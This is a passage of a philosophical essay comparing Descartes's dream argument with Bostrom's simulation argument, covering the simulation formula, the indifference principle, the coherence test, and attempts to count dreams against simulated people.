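# Dreams and the simulation argument: which is the better model for a mind's experiences

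## The simulation argument and why dreams are compared with it

A dream is a series of experiences that a sleeping brain produces with little help from the senses. The dreamer may walk through a town or miss a train, and usually believes it is all real until waking. Philosophers have long used dreams to ask how anyone can be sure of the world around them. More recently, they have also considered simulated people, conscious beings whose minds and surroundings both come from a computation. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argued that such people may one day vastly outnumber everyone else, and that if they do, we are probably simulated people ourselves. The simulation argument consists of this reasoning and the ways of escaping its conclusion.

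In both dreams and simulations, a mind finds itself in a world that something has generated for it. Dreams are common, while nobody has yet built a simulated person. This raises the questions of which a person should worry about and whether dreams weaken the simulation argument. They might, because if counting generated worlds against the real one shows that we probably live in a simulation, the same counting might show that we are probably dreaming. Hardly anyone will accept that conclusion, so the counting may be at fault. Whether this objection is fair to Bostrom depends on exactly what he counts and how he gets from a count to a belief.

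### What Bostrom assumes and what he counts

The simulation argument requires that a computer could host a conscious mind. Bostrom calls this assumption substrate independence. It holds that experience depends on the right computational structure, which silicon could carry as well as brain tissue does. He needs only a fairly modest version, in which a computation that copied a human brain in fine detail, say synapse by synapse, would have experiences. This version doesn't require that a program be conscious merely because it behaves like a person.

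Bostrom assumes this, but not everyone accepts it. One dispute is about how exact the copy has to be. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith points to neurons that fire in synchrony, where small differences in timing might matter. David Chalmers replies that a simulation has to be humanlike, not a perfect copy of anyone, and that real brains are too noisy to rely on infinite precision. Dreams need no such assumption, since a living brain generates them.

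Bostrom estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations, assuming 100 billion human lives of 50 years each and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second to run one brain. Multiplying these figures gives a total about ten times higher, but the difference doesn't affect his argument. A computer with the mass of a large planet might manage 10^42 operations per second, so even on the corrected figures it could simulate all of human mental life in about fifteen millionths of a second. He thinks the surroundings would add little computation, because the program can leave out the inside of the Earth, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail when somebody looks. He calls this an ancestor simulation, in which the simulators rerun their own history, including the people in it.

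The formula needs three quantities:

- $f_P$ is the fraction of civilisations at our level of technology that survive to a "posthuman" stage, where they have most of the technical powers that physical law and available resources permit.
- $f_I$ is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor simulations, or that contain at least some individuals with both the interest and the means.
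- $N_I$ is the average number of ancestor simulations that an interested civilisation runs.

Suppose that $H$ people live in an average civilisation before it becomes posthuman. Each ancestor simulation reruns such a history and so adds another $H$ people, all of them simulated. For every $H$ unsimulated people there are then, on average, $f_P f_I N_I H$ simulated ones. Divide the simulated people by the total, cancel $H$, and the result is $f_{sim}$, the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations:

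$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P \, f_I \, N_I}{f_P \, f_I \, N_I + 1}$$

Even deliberately low numbers give a high $f_{sim}$. If one civilisation in ten reaches the posthuman stage ($f_P = 0.1$), one in a hundred of those is interested in running ancestor simulations ($f_I = 0.01$), and each of these runs a million ($N_I = 1{,}000{,}000$), then the product is 1,000 and $f_{sim}$ is 1000/1001, or about 99.9%. A million is a tiny number of runs for a planet-sized computer, but even with $N_I$ held there, $f_P$ times $f_I$ would have to fall to one in a million before simulated people made up only half of the total, and to about one in a hundred million before they made up one per cent.

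This is where the three alternatives come from. Since $N_I$ could be enormous, at least one of the following has to hold:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level reach the posthuman stage ($f_P \approx 0$).
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run ancestor simulations ($f_I \approx 0$).
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations ($f_{sim} \approx 1$).

Bostrom does not conclude that the third alternative is true. A reader who expects civilisations like ours to destroy themselves can accept every step of his argument and still think that we live in the original world. The second alternative requires practically every advanced civilisation either to have no wealthy individuals who want to run simulations or to stop them from doing so, and mild disapproval would not be enough for that.

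The formula has several weaknesses. Cancelling $H$ assumes that the histories people simulate are about as populous as histories in general. In *A patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011), Bostrom and Kulczycki reported a bug in the original argument and offered two repairs that keep the conclusion. Chalmers discusses several more problems in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, which accompany his book on virtual worlds. Many simulations would probably be local, covering much less than a whole history, though he thinks this changes the figures by only a couple of orders of magnitude. He considers it a more serious problem that the formula leaves out unsimulated beings with human-type experiences who come after the posthuman stage, such as robots, or biological humans who re-enact history on other planets. If there are enough of these beings, simulated people are no longer the majority.

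Chalmers also finds it arbitrary that Bostrom includes extinction and lack of interest as alternatives in the conclusion but treats substrate independence as an assumption. In the version Chalmers prefers, we should be highly confident that we are simulated, or that humanlike simulated people are impossible, or that they are possible but few unsimulated beings like us will create them. This version seems better because a reader who doubts that computers can be conscious can place that doubt under the second alternative.

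### From a count to a credence

The argument so far does not establish what any particular person should believe. For that, Bostrom needs the concept of credence, a degree of confidence in a claim on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who has seen a fair coin tossed but has not yet seen it land has a credence of 0.5 in heads.

He also needs a rule that connects credences with counts. The indifference principle is the rule that a person should divide their credence evenly among all the beings they might be, given what they experience. If 999 out of every 1,000 beings who fit the description are simulated, the person's credence in being simulated should be 0.999. Bostrom writes it as

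$$Cr(SIM \mid f_{sim} = x) = x$$

which reads: given that a fraction $x$ of observers with human-type experiences are simulated, one's credence in being simulated should equal $x$.

Bostrom's main illustration comes from genetics. Suppose that some percentage of the population carries a DNA sequence that has no noticeable effects and is unrelated to any other trait. A person who has never had a gene test should let their credence in carrying the sequence match that percentage. The carriers' different minds and lives don't matter, as long as none of those differences bears on who is a carrier. Bostrom thinks the same reasoning applies to being simulated. He adds an argument from betting: if almost everybody is simulated and everybody bets on being simulated, almost everybody wins.

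The even split holds only while a person has no information about which of the candidates they are, and the comparison with dreams depends on this condition. A carrier who knew that the sequence causes red hair could get such information from a mirror. Bostrom allows similar exceptions for simulations. In 2026 he told Raskin, in *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, that people whom simulators would be especially likely to pick, with Donald Trump and Elon Musk as extreme cases, have somewhat more reason than others to suspect a simulation, though he did not think the effect was huge. Philosophers also dispute the principle itself, and Chalmers defends only a weak form, in which the even split is a default that special reasons can override.

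Given this principle, if alternative 3 is true and almost all people like us are simulated, we should be almost certain that we are too. Chalmers points out that if the third alternative is worded as "we should be confident that we are simulated", the reasoning supports high confidence that one of the three is true but does not strictly prove it. It also leaves open how to divide one's credence among them, and Bostrom has never claimed to know much about that. In the 2003 paper he suggested dividing it roughly evenly, about a third for each. In a newspaper article from the same year, *The Simulation Argument* (2003), he wrote of a "significant probability" that the reader lives in a simulation and added that he meant this literally. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) says "substantial probability" and declines to give a number, partly because a number would suggest more precision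 than he has. He sees no very strong evidence for or against any of the three, and he suspects that many of the people who find one of them obvious are overconfident.

### A probability where older arguments had a possibility

Stories about people who are wrong about everything are far older than computers. Descartes imagined a demon who constantly deceives him, and he also asked how he could tell that he was not dreaming. Modern philosophers prefer a brain in a vat, to which a machine feeds false sensations. The sceptic's argument usually requires only that such a story be possible, whether or not any brains in vats exist. Nothing in the victim's experience rules the story out, so the victim cannot be certain that it is false, and the sceptic concludes that the victim does not know it to be false.

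Bostrom denies that his argument belongs to this family of sceptical arguments. Even if we knew that simulated people were a minute fraction of all people, we could not be completely certain that we were not among them, but he would find that uninteresting. Likewise, an infinite universe may contain a few brains in vats, but he thinks nobody has grounds for serious doubt as long as they are rare enough compared with brains in skulls. Unlike the sceptic, he begins by trusting the scientific account of physics and computers, and then argues that it gives us reason to raise our credence in the three-way conclusion.

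Descartes's question about dreaming belongs with the demon and the vat if he needs only the possibility that he is dreaming. But dreams, unlike demons and vats, already exist in great numbers. Someone who wanted to turn the old doubt into a claim about probability could try to count them, without having to guess at future technology or settle whether silicon can feel.

Bostrom has considered in general terms whether his argument can be copied. The FAQ describes a "terraformation argument", on which either almost no civilisations become able to seed other planets with life, or almost none choose to, or we almost certainly live on a seeded planet. He has no objection to such copies and says they are compatible with the original, but each must be judged separately by checking whether its factual premises hold. For instance, he notes that the terraformation argument requires civilisations to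 be unable to detect directly whether their planet was seeded.

Bostrom does not apply this test to dreams. A dream version of the argument might fail on a premise that the simulation version satisfies, in which case it would not undermine the original. If it passes every check, anyone who accepts the simulation argument must also give a high credence to the possibility that they are dreaming, or find a fault in the reasoning that the two arguments share.

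### What Bostrom himself takes from dreams

In the FAQ, Bostrom uses dreams to help answer a common objection, that a simulation would have flaws and its inhabitants would notice them. He replies that the simulators could avoid flaws or edit the memory of anyone who saw one. Our own brains, without any technology, usually keep us from realising that we are dreaming, even though the typical dream is full of fantastic anomalies. He concludes that an advanced civilisation could surely keep simulated people from noticing flaws.

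He returns to the point when he discusses whether a realistic simulation is feasible. Dreamers believe their dreams are real despite having years of waking life to compare them with, so a simulated person, who may never have known anything except the simulation, should be even easier to fool. *Dreams vs. Argumentum ad Lapidem*, an essay on Brian Tomasik's website, quotes an earlier wording of the remark and describes three dreams in which the essay's author was convinced that he was not dreaming.

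The comparison with dreams answers the objection about flaws, but it proves less than it may seem to. It shows that a mind can be in a generated world without realising it, but not that anyone can generate a world without flaws, because Bostrom himself describes dreams as full of flaws that the dreamer fails to react to. Dreams are therefore good evidence that simulators could interfere with the observer, but little evidence that they could get the world right. Dreams also provide no evidence of how many simulations there are, which we would need to know to use the formula.

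Anyone who relies on the remark also grants that feeling sure of being awake is weak evidence of being awake. That is most of what a dream version of the simulation argument would need. The rest depends on how common dreams are relative to waking experiences and how closely the two resemble each other.

Bostrom's formula counts people. Someone who dreams every night of their life counts once, as an unsimulated person, and their dreams are not counted. A critic who says that dreams outnumber simulations has to choose another unit, perhaps whole dreams, hours, or moments of experience (short stretches of conscious life, for instance one second each), and different units could give very different totals.

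Likeness matters because the indifference principle applies only when people have no information about which kind of experience they are having. An ancestor simulation copies the simulators' past on purpose, so life inside it should feel much like life outside, whereas nobody designs dreams to match waking life. Bostrom says in the FAQ that he concentrated on ancestor simulations because the method is more solid there, and that it is less clear whether indifference could extend to very different moments of experience. If dreams are different enough, reading a page of connected prose gives a person evidence against dreaming, much as looking in a mirror gives a person evidence about whether they carry a gene for red hair. But the person has to be able to use that evidence, and Bostrom observes that dreamers usually fail to notice the clues around them.

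## Descartes's dream argument

The best-known version of the doubt about dreaming is in René Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). Dream scepticism is the view that the possibility of dreaming undermines knowledge, or high confidence, about the world around us. Descartes raised the doubt in the First Meditation to see which of his beliefs would survive it, but he ultimately rejected dream scepticism, and by the end of the Sixth Meditation he thought he had answered the doubt.

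Descartes was looking for something certain, so he decided to withhold assent from any belief he found a reason to doubt. Because checking his beliefs one at a time would have been an endless task, he questioned the source of most of them, the senses.

### From the fireside to the dream

Descartes begins with ordinary illusions. The senses mislead us about things that are very small or far away, as when a square tower looks round from a distance. These mistakes don't discredit the senses in general, because we know when they are likely and can usually correct them by looking more closely. Stroud (1984), in *The Problem of the External World*, compares the senses to a car that starts every morning for two years at sea level and then fails on a freezing mountain top. That failure gives its owner no reason to distrust it at sea level.

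So Descartes turns to a case with nearly ideal conditions, in which he is sitting by the fire in a winter robe with a piece of paper in his hands. He says that doubting this would put him with the madmen who believe they are pumpkins or made of glass. Stroud explains that the scene matters because nobody could be in a better position to learn something through the senses, so if Descartes doesn't know that he is sitting there, nobody knows anything that way. The reasoning resembles a proof about one isosceles triangle, which holds for all isosceles triangles as long as it uses nothing peculiar to the one on the page.

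Descartes remembers that in his sleep he has often been sure he was sitting by the fire in his robe, when he was undressed in bed. He objects that his eyes are now open, that he is moving his hand on purpose, and that nothing in sleep is so distinct. But he recalls that similar thoughts have fooled him in his sleep before. He concludes that there are "no certain indicators" for telling waking from sleep, and the confusion almost persuades him that he is asleep.

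Set out in steps, and with one premise added that Descartes leaves unstated, the argument runs:

1. Whatever people know about the world around them, they know through the senses.
2. If anyone can know anything in this way, a person in Descartes's position can know that they are sitting by the fire.
3. That person could have the same experience in a dream.
4. So they cannot tell through the senses whether they are awake.
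5. They know that they are sitting by the fire only if they know that they are not dreaming it.
6. So they do not know that they are sitting by the fire, and nobody knows anything about the world around them.

The argument depends on premise 5, which is unstated. Without it, someone could accept that Descartes could dream of sitting by the fire and still hold that, being awake, he knows where he is.

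Premise 3 requires less than it seems to. Stroud points out that Descartes need never have dreamt of a fire, or of anything at all, as long as such a dream is possible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming*, Descartes needs a stronger claim, that dreams are "protean", or able to reproduce any waking experience. If there were one experience that no dream could copy, a person could be sure of being awake while having it. The philosopher John Locke proposed the pain of being in a fire as such an experience. Researchers have since found that sharp, localised pain does occur in dreams, though rarely. Even if Locke was right about real agony, his example would hardly help someone sitting comfortably beside the fire to tell whether they were awake.

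An argument about probability, like Bostrom's, does not need premise 5, because it concerns how confident people should be, not whether they know. But it needs more than premise 3, because the possibility of a convincing dream of the fireside does not show how often such dreams happen.

### Two doubts and two kinds of likeness

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Descartes' Epistemology*, the philosopher Lex Newman separates two doubts that readers often treat as one. The Now Dreaming doubt is about whether one is awake at this moment, granting that one is sometimes awake. The Always Dreaming doubt is about whether one has ever been awake. Newman finds both in the *Meditations*, though he notes that most interpreters do not find the second there.

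Both doubts depend on dreams being like waking experience, and this can mean two things. Most people have had dreams that convinced them at the time and seemed ridiculous at breakfast. Such dreams are like waking life only as judged during the dream. Descartes's dream of the fireside still seems to him, when he looks back on it, just like the real thing. The strength of each doubt depends partly on which kind of likeness dreams have:

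| | Dreams seem real only while they last | Some dreams also seem real in retrospect |
|---|---|---|
| **Now Dreaming doubt** | Feeling sure of being awake does not prove that one is, but waking people may have other ways to tell | Even a careful comparison by a waking person may turn up no difference |
| **Always Dreaming doubt** | Proves nothing without a further premise about what causes waking experience | Needs the same premise, since looking back is itself part of the experience in doubt |

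Lecture notes from Pomona College describe an old reply to the Now Dreaming doubt, which is that perhaps people cannot tell dreaming from waking while asleep, but they can while awake. Hobbes argued in 1651 that waking life lacks the absurdity of dreams, and that a waking person can see this even though a dreamer is too caught up in the absurdity to notice it. Similarly, drunk people may feel sober, but sober people can still know that they are sober. The reply is much weaker if some dreams still seem coherent after waking, because then a clear-headed person comparing them with waking life won't always find a difference.

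Newman thinks that the doubt is equally strong either way. That seems right for Descartes, who wants complete certainty and loses it once he can conceive of a dream this convincing. But the difference between the two kinds of likeness matters a lot to someone who only wants to know how probable it is that they are dreaming, because a dream that looks absurd afterwards contained clues, even if the dreamer missed them.

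The Always Dreaming doubt needs the extra premise that, for all anyone knows, the processes behind so-called waking experience have no more to do with outside objects than the processes behind dreams. Descartes supplies this premise in the later Meditations. He doesn't believe that the things he sees in dreams come from objects outside him, and he asks why he should believe it of the things he sees when awake. Some unknown faculty of his own mind might produce both. He has access only to the experiences, not to what produces them, so this doubt would remain even if he could show that he had got out of bed that morning.

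The likeness of dreams to waking life could not by itself have led Descartes to his conclusion, because "any experience could be a dream" does not imply that all of them could be. Any runner in a race may finish last, but they cannot all finish last. Newman distinguishes the "universal possibility of delusion" from the "possibility of universal delusion". Peter Simpson, in *The Dream Argument and Descartes' First Meditation*, recalls the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example that it makes no sense to speak of counterfeit coins if there are no genuine ones. Critics have used this to argue that the dream argument defeats itself. It also supports the narrower point that even if any coin in a purse may be fake, that is no evidence that every coin ever made is.

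Evidence of how often people dream can support the Now Dreaming doubt, but not the Always Dreaming doubt. That evidence comes from people who woke up and reported their dreams, and from researchers who were awake to write the reports down. Anyone who believes it has already granted that people are sometimes awake.

### What dreams leave alone, and why Descartes adds a demon

Descartes supposes that he is asleep and asks what would still be true. He compares dreams to paintings. A painter makes a satyr by mixing the limbs of real animals, and even a creature unlike anything ever seen would have real colours. Descartes's hands and head might likewise be imaginary, but a dream must still be made up of simpler elements such as shape, number, place and time. He decides that physics, astronomy and medicine are doubtful, since they concern complicated objects that may not exist. Arithmetic and geometry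 don't depend on whether their objects exist, so two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep, and a square never has more than four sides.

To doubt these, Descartes needs a stronger story. Perhaps an all-powerful God makes him go wrong every time he adds two and three. According to *Central Works of Philosophy v2*, such a creator deceives him by designing his mind so that a false sum seems obviously true. Descartes thinks that denying God's existence does not help, because the weaker the cause of his own existence, the more likely it is that his mind is defective. Since God is supposed to be good, Descartes instead imagines a malicious demon with the power to make the sky, the earth and his own body into illusions. Newman argues that the deceiver's identity hardly matters, because Descartes is disturbed by the possibility that his mind is faulty, however it came about.

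According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015), Descartes's evil demon, unlike dreams, casts doubt even on general truths such as those of arithmetic. The demon's deception is also permanent, whereas on some readings a dreamer is deceived only for a while. Descartes treats the demon as a fiction, while dreams really happen.

A computer simulation resembles the demon more closely. Someone outside produces everything the simulated person experiences, and that person may have no life outside the simulation to wake up to. Whoever controls the program could in principle interfere with the person's reasoning as well as their perceptions, though an ancestor simulation would have little reason to make people miscalculate. But simulators might just be curious about their own history, and need not be malicious or even want to deceive anyone. In this respect a simulation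 is more like a dream, which also deceives people without anyone intending it.

Popular depictions of simulation often borrow from both waking life and dreams. According to the same encyclopedia entry, the philosopher Andy Clark thinks the film *The Matrix* is so gripping because the characters' senses and intellect work exactly as in ordinary waking life in some parts, while other parts have the sudden shifts and muddled reasoning of dreams.

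### The coherence test

Descartes returns to dreams at the end of the Sixth Meditation, where he calls his earlier worry ridiculous. He has now noticed that memory connects waking events with the rest of a person's life but never connects dreams in this way. This large difference gives him a coherence test for being awake. If a man suddenly appeared and then vanished, and Descartes could not tell where he had come from or gone, Descartes would reasonably take him for a phantom. When he can see where things come from and where they are, and can link them without a break to the rest of his life, he is certain that he is awake.

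Descartes says that a person can tell waking from dreaming by checking an experience with all the senses, memory and the understanding. If none of these contradicts the others, he argues, the person cannot be wrong, because God is not a deceiver. He admits that people rarely have time to check this carefully, so they will often make mistakes.

Hobbes objected that a man could dream that his dream fits in with a long series of past events, as Newman recounts in an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology*. Hobbes also asked whether an atheist could use the test. Descartes replied that a dreamer cannot really connect his dream with the past, though he may dream that he does. He added that an atheist can infer from memory that he is awake, but cannot be certain that the test is good enough without knowing that a non-deceiving God created him.

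Another critic, the Jesuit Pierre Bourdin, raised a similar difficulty for Descartes's view that clear and distinct ideas are a mark of truth. He objected that a dreamer may seem to have such an idea when it is false. If so, a dreamer may also find it perfectly clear that the experience passes the test.

In his reply to Hobbes, Descartes distinguishes passing the test from seeming to pass it, which lets him say that only waking people pass. But people taking the test can tell only that they seem to pass, and they need to know whether that appearance is misleading. For a reader who does not share Descartes's confidence in God, the test therefore remains sound in theory but cannot provide certainty.

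The coherence test may still provide good evidence, just as a medical test can be worth taking even if it sometimes gives the wrong result. If waking people nearly always seem to pass the test when they try it, and dreamers seldom do, then someone who seems to pass has good reason to think they are awake. Crocker (2019) takes this more modest approach, proposing to compare one's present experience with memories of dreams and with the much larger and often sharper stock of memories of waking life. He concedes that he would do this badly if he were asleep. The philosopher Thomas Grundmann instead suggests that people who notice that they can reflect critically have good reason to think they are awake.

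The strength of such evidence varies from person to person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dreaming describes people with narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, who confuse dreams with reality. Some believe for days or weeks that a dreamed event took place, and a few have acted on such beliefs with legal consequences. Their dreams fit their memories of their lives well enough that they still mistake them for real events after waking, which Descartes said could not happen.

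Newman points out that someone who wrongly assumes they are awake does no actual harm by what they decide, whereas someone who wrongly assumes they are dreaming might step off a real roof. This is a practical reason to assume one is awake, but it applies less well to simulations. A simulated person may share their world with other conscious beings, who can be hurt whether or not anything outside the computer changes.

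A more serious limit of the test is that it addresses only the Now Dreaming doubt, because it compares one stretch of experience with a remembered life that it takes for granted. A lifelong dream could be perfectly orderly, and so could an ancestor simulation, where visitors would arrive through the door and yesterday's letter would still be on the table. The coherence that lets a reader dismiss the thought that they are dreaming is therefore not evidence against being simulated.

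### What earlier writers had seen

In the *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies*, Hobbes agreed that Descartes's doubt was sound but regretted that so original a thinker should publish "this old stuff", which Plato and other ancient writers had already discussed. Descartes answered that he had never offered it as new. He said he needed to raise the doubt to answer it later, as a medical writer has to describe a disease before explaining the cure.

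Some older versions of the argument raise points that Descartes passes over. The Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi, in the fourth century BC, described dreaming that he was a butterfly and waking unsure whether he was a man who had dreamt he was a butterfly or a butterfly dreaming he was a man. Descartes doubts that he is sitting by the fire and that he has hands, but in his dream he is still Descartes. Zhuangzi's dreamer may be wrong about what kind of creature he is, and a simulated person who believed they were made of flesh would be making a similar mistake. The book that bears Zhuangzi's name also describes how people sometimes try to interpret a dream while they are still dreaming it. Hobbes's objection to the coherence test relies on the same possibility.

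The Pyrrhonists, ancient sceptics who aimed to suspend judgement, treated dreaming and waking as one of many cases where things appear differently under different conditions. They asked for an independent reason to trust one appearance over the other, whereas Descartes assumes that the dream is the deceptive one. Augustine thought the problem was manageable because people can tell dreams from real perception in retrospect, in effect denying that dreams still seem like real perception after waking. Montaigne, writing in the century before Descartes, worried less about dreams at night than about the many reveries and illusions people have while awake. If he was right, being awake does not guarantee that we see things as they are.

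### Must one first know that one is awake?

None of this explains why Descartes must rule out dreaming before he can know that he is by the fire. Stroud thinks the whole problem depends on this requirement, which is premise 5. He distinguishes it from the claim, which hardly anyone would deny, that a person who dreams something does not thereby know it. The philosopher G. E. Moore told of a Duke of Devonshire who dreamt that he was giving a speech in the House of Lords and woke to find that he was giving one. The duke's belief was true only by coincidence, because nothing connected it with what was happening around him. Premise 5 is far more demanding, because it implies that even people who are wide awake know nothing of their surroundings unless they know that they are awake.

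Stroud argues that nobody could ever meet this condition. Suppose there is a test that only waking people can pass. To use it, a person has to know that it works. That is a fact about the world, so by premise 5 they could have learned it only when they already knew they were awake. Even if they somehow know that the test works, they must also know that they really passed it and did not just dream that they passed. This takes a further test, which they might also be dreaming, and so on without end. Hobbes's complaint about the coherence test therefore applies to every possible test, as long as premise 5 stands.

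The premise is appealing because it resembles a rule that people follow every day. If someone identifies a bird in the garden as a goldfinch only because it is yellow, they do not know that it is a goldfinch until they can rule out a canary, which is also yellow. Dreaming looks like one more possibility to rule out.

Stroud finds the rule difficult to state exactly. If a person had to rule out everything incompatible with what they claim to know, they would have to know all the consequences of their knowledge, and nobody would know the simple axioms of arithmetic without knowing every theorem that follows from them. A weaker rule requires them to rule out only what they know to be incompatible with the claim. This covers the canary but not the dream, because, as the duke found, one can dream of something while it is really happening. To cover the dream, the rule must require them to rule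 out whatever they know to be incompatible with their *knowing* the thing. Stroud thinks that if people really hold themselves to this rule, the sceptic is right, and nobody knows that there are chairs or even other people.

One of the main replies to Descartes is that people do not require themselves to prove they are not dreaming before they claim to know something. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin held that a birdwatcher who identifies a goldfinch has to rule out only the possibilities that there is some particular reason to raise, which may include that it is a canary. The birdwatcher does not have to consider whether the bird is stuffed unless something about it looks wrong. On this view, a person by the fire who is awake, and has no reason to suspect otherwise, knows that they are there without having proved that they are not dreaming.

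Austin's reply is more convincing against demons than against dreams. Nobody has any evidence of demons, but nearly everyone remembers mistaking a dream for reality, which seems to be some reason to raise the possibility of dreaming. Bostrom's argument, if it works, also provides a reason to raise the possibility of simulation. A person awake by a fire and another dreaming of the same scene could both decide that they had no special reason for doubt, though only the one who was awake would know anything about a fire. Rejecting premise 5 may rescue that person's knowledge, but it does not settle how confident either of them should be of being awake.

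## Counting dreams against simulated people

One way to start estimating how confident we should be that we are awake is to count, as Bostrom does with simulations. The philosopher Tim Sommers uses such a count to challenge the simulation argument. He asks why the idea that there are many simulations and only one reality should favour simulation, when there are also many more dreams than dreamers. He adds that the simulators presumably dream too. If a large number of generated worlds were enough to make it likely that we are in one, a dream would seem more likely than a simulation, since people already dream every night.

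Counting dreams fits the popular version of the simulation argument better than Bostrom's. *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020) describes the popular version as a count of simulated realities against unsimulated ones, and connects it with Elon Musk's remark that the chance of our living in "base reality" is one in billions. Each dream can be counted as another reality, but Bostrom counts people. Whether dreams pose a problem for his argument therefore depends on whether we count realities or people, and on whether there are any simulated people to count.

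### Minds known to exist

Dreaming minds certainly exist. Simulated minds can exist only if substrate independence holds to some extent, and Godfrey-Smith (2023) argues in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* that there is not much of it. He thinks even a millisecond's difference in a brain process makes a slight difference to experience.

Such details may matter a great deal. Godfrey-Smith tentatively favors a view he takes from Bruno van Swinderen, who studies fly brains, that experience depends on two kinds of electrical activity: the sharp pulses neurons send one another, and slower oscillations that spread across large parts of the brain. The oscillations make neurons more or less ready to fire, and the firing alters the oscillations. A slight change in when a neuron fires can change which group of cells it acts with. A computer could store the voltage at every point and keep updating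 it, but Godfrey-Smith says this would only represent the oscillations. He thinks a conscious machine would need a real version of the process inside it.

He also rejects a well-known argument for substrate independence, in which someone's neurons are replaced one at a time with artificial parts. If the person went on behaving exactly as before, it would be odd to suppose their experience had faded, so the artificial brain is probably conscious. Godfrey-Smith replies that the behaviour would not stay exactly the same. A hand would move a millimetre further or a word would come a millisecond late. These differences would grow as more neurons were replaced, and he sees no reason to assume that experience would be unaffected.

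Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, answers that the parts of a running computer really affect one another, so the simulation reproduces the structure of the oscillations, at some level of abstraction, rather than merely describing it. He says the replacement argument needs only humanlike behaviour without big anomalies, such as people reporting that their experiences are fading, so small differences in timing don't undermine it.

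That seems a good defence of the replacement argument against the point about milliseconds. It leaves open whether the level of abstraction that a computer can reproduce is the level that matters for consciousness, and Chalmers agrees that this is the real disagreement. He suggests that surgeons may replace neurons in the coming decades, which would give us evidence. But people who believe consciousness is biological might distrust a patient's report that everything felt normal, because the replacement parts would be helping to produce the report.

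Chalmers then tries to show that even a doubter can't ignore simulation. Suppose someone gives only 10% credence to the claim that conscious, humanlike simulated people are possible, and 10% to the claim that unsimulated beings will create many of them. If the two claims are independent, the credence that most humanlike beings are simulated should be 1%. In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) replies that he accepts the first 10% but not the second. He thinks the chance that someone will create billions of people in enough detail to include all their hot showers and skateboard crashes is far below 1%.

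The dispute is partly about motives. Chalmers expects simulators to have the same reasons for running simulations that people have today, including science and prediction. Godfrey-Smith asks why a research project would need to simulate a whole world when it could be very local, and he thinks a world with as much suffering as ours would make rather sadistic entertainment. The two credences are also connected, because simulated people are much easier to make, and so more likely to be numerous, if ordinary software can be conscious than if each of them needs special hardware. A doubter who multiplies the two figures as if they were independent will get too low an answer, unless the second 10% already assumes the first claim.

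We can establish that dreams exist without multiplying credences like these. The philosopher Norman Malcolm doubted that dreams are experiences at all, but most researchers who count them assume that they are. The remaining question is how much dreaming there is compared with other experience.

### From Plato's hours to Westerhoff's seconds

Plato's *Theaetetus* had already brought time into the question. In it, Socrates asks what proof anyone could give that he and Theaetetus are awake and talking rather than asleep and dreaming the conversation. Theaetetus can't think of any, because the two states correspond so closely. Socrates adds that we spend as much time asleep as awake, and that in each state we insist with equal confidence that whatever appears to us at the time is true.

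Socrates wants to show that the opinions we hold in dreams and those we hold awake have equal standing, as part of a discussion of whether knowledge is perception. He is not yet making an argument about probability. When he turns to madness, which takes up less time than sanity, he asks whether the length of time should settle which opinions are true, and Theaetetus calls the idea absurd. Theaetetus is right that a belief doesn't become true by lasting longer, but the length of time can still be relevant to how likely it is that a given moment belongs to a dream.

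Westerhoff's *What is the probability that you are dreaming right now?* estimates that probability by dividing conscious life into moments of experience, one per second. Someone who sleeps for eight hours is awake for sixteen, or 57,600 seconds. Westerhoff assumes that people dream only in REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements, and that this takes up 20% of the night's 28,800 seconds, or 5,760. He concludes that one in ten moments happens in a dream, and that the chance that you are dreaming now is therefore one in ten.

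The division is slightly wrong. There are 5,760 dreaming seconds *for every* 57,600 waking ones, which is a ratio of one to ten, but the dreaming seconds also belong in the total:

$$\frac{5{,}760}{57{,}600 + 5{,}760} = \frac{5{,}760}{63{,}360} = \frac{1}{11}$$

A reader named Fred pointed this out in a comment under the article. Westerhoff's book makes the same mistake, in a passage that appears in The Marginalian's *reality a very short introduction* (2012). Westerhoff compares his figure with the chance of winning a lottery jackpot, about one in 14 million, and the comparison is almost as striking if the figure is one in eleven.

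Other assumptions affect the share more than the slip does. If REM sleep takes up 25% of the night, the top of Westerhoff's range, the share rises to one in nine. He also admits that an hour of dull routine may not contain 3,600 conscious moments, because the mind often wanders. If only half our waking seconds counted, dreams would make up one moment in six. A second of dreaming might also hold more or less experience than a second of waking, although he cites laboratory evidence that the two run at about the same speed.

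Westerhoff's count, once corrected, gives a probability of being awake of only 91%, and most people are far more confident than that. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *1% Skepticism*, takes dream scepticism seriously and still gives a credence of only about 0.1%, give or take a factor of ten, to the possibility that he is dreaming. He says he is much more confident of being awake than of getting at least one head in four tosses of a coin (a probability of almost 94%). His confidence is higher because he relies on the detail and stability of his present experience, which the count ignores. Westerhoff also allows that people might use tests to become more confident than the count implies, though he is unsure how much the results should move them.

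### The unit decides the result

Let $N_0$ be the number of unsimulated people and $N_s$ the number of simulated people. Suppose they all live for 70 years, sleep and dream alike, and have four dreams a night, a figure chosen only for illustration. A life then contains $4 \times 365 \times 70 = 102{,}200$ dreams.

If the unit is people, the simulated fraction is $N_s/(N_0+N_s)$, however much anyone dreams.

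If we count whole dreams, they far outnumber simulated people. However many simulations are run, the number of dreams, $102{,}200\,(N_0+N_s)$, is greater than $N_s$, because each additional simulated person adds 102,200 dreams. Even if simulated people never dreamt, the dreams of unsimulated people would outnumber simulated people until there were 102,200 simulated people for every unsimulated person.

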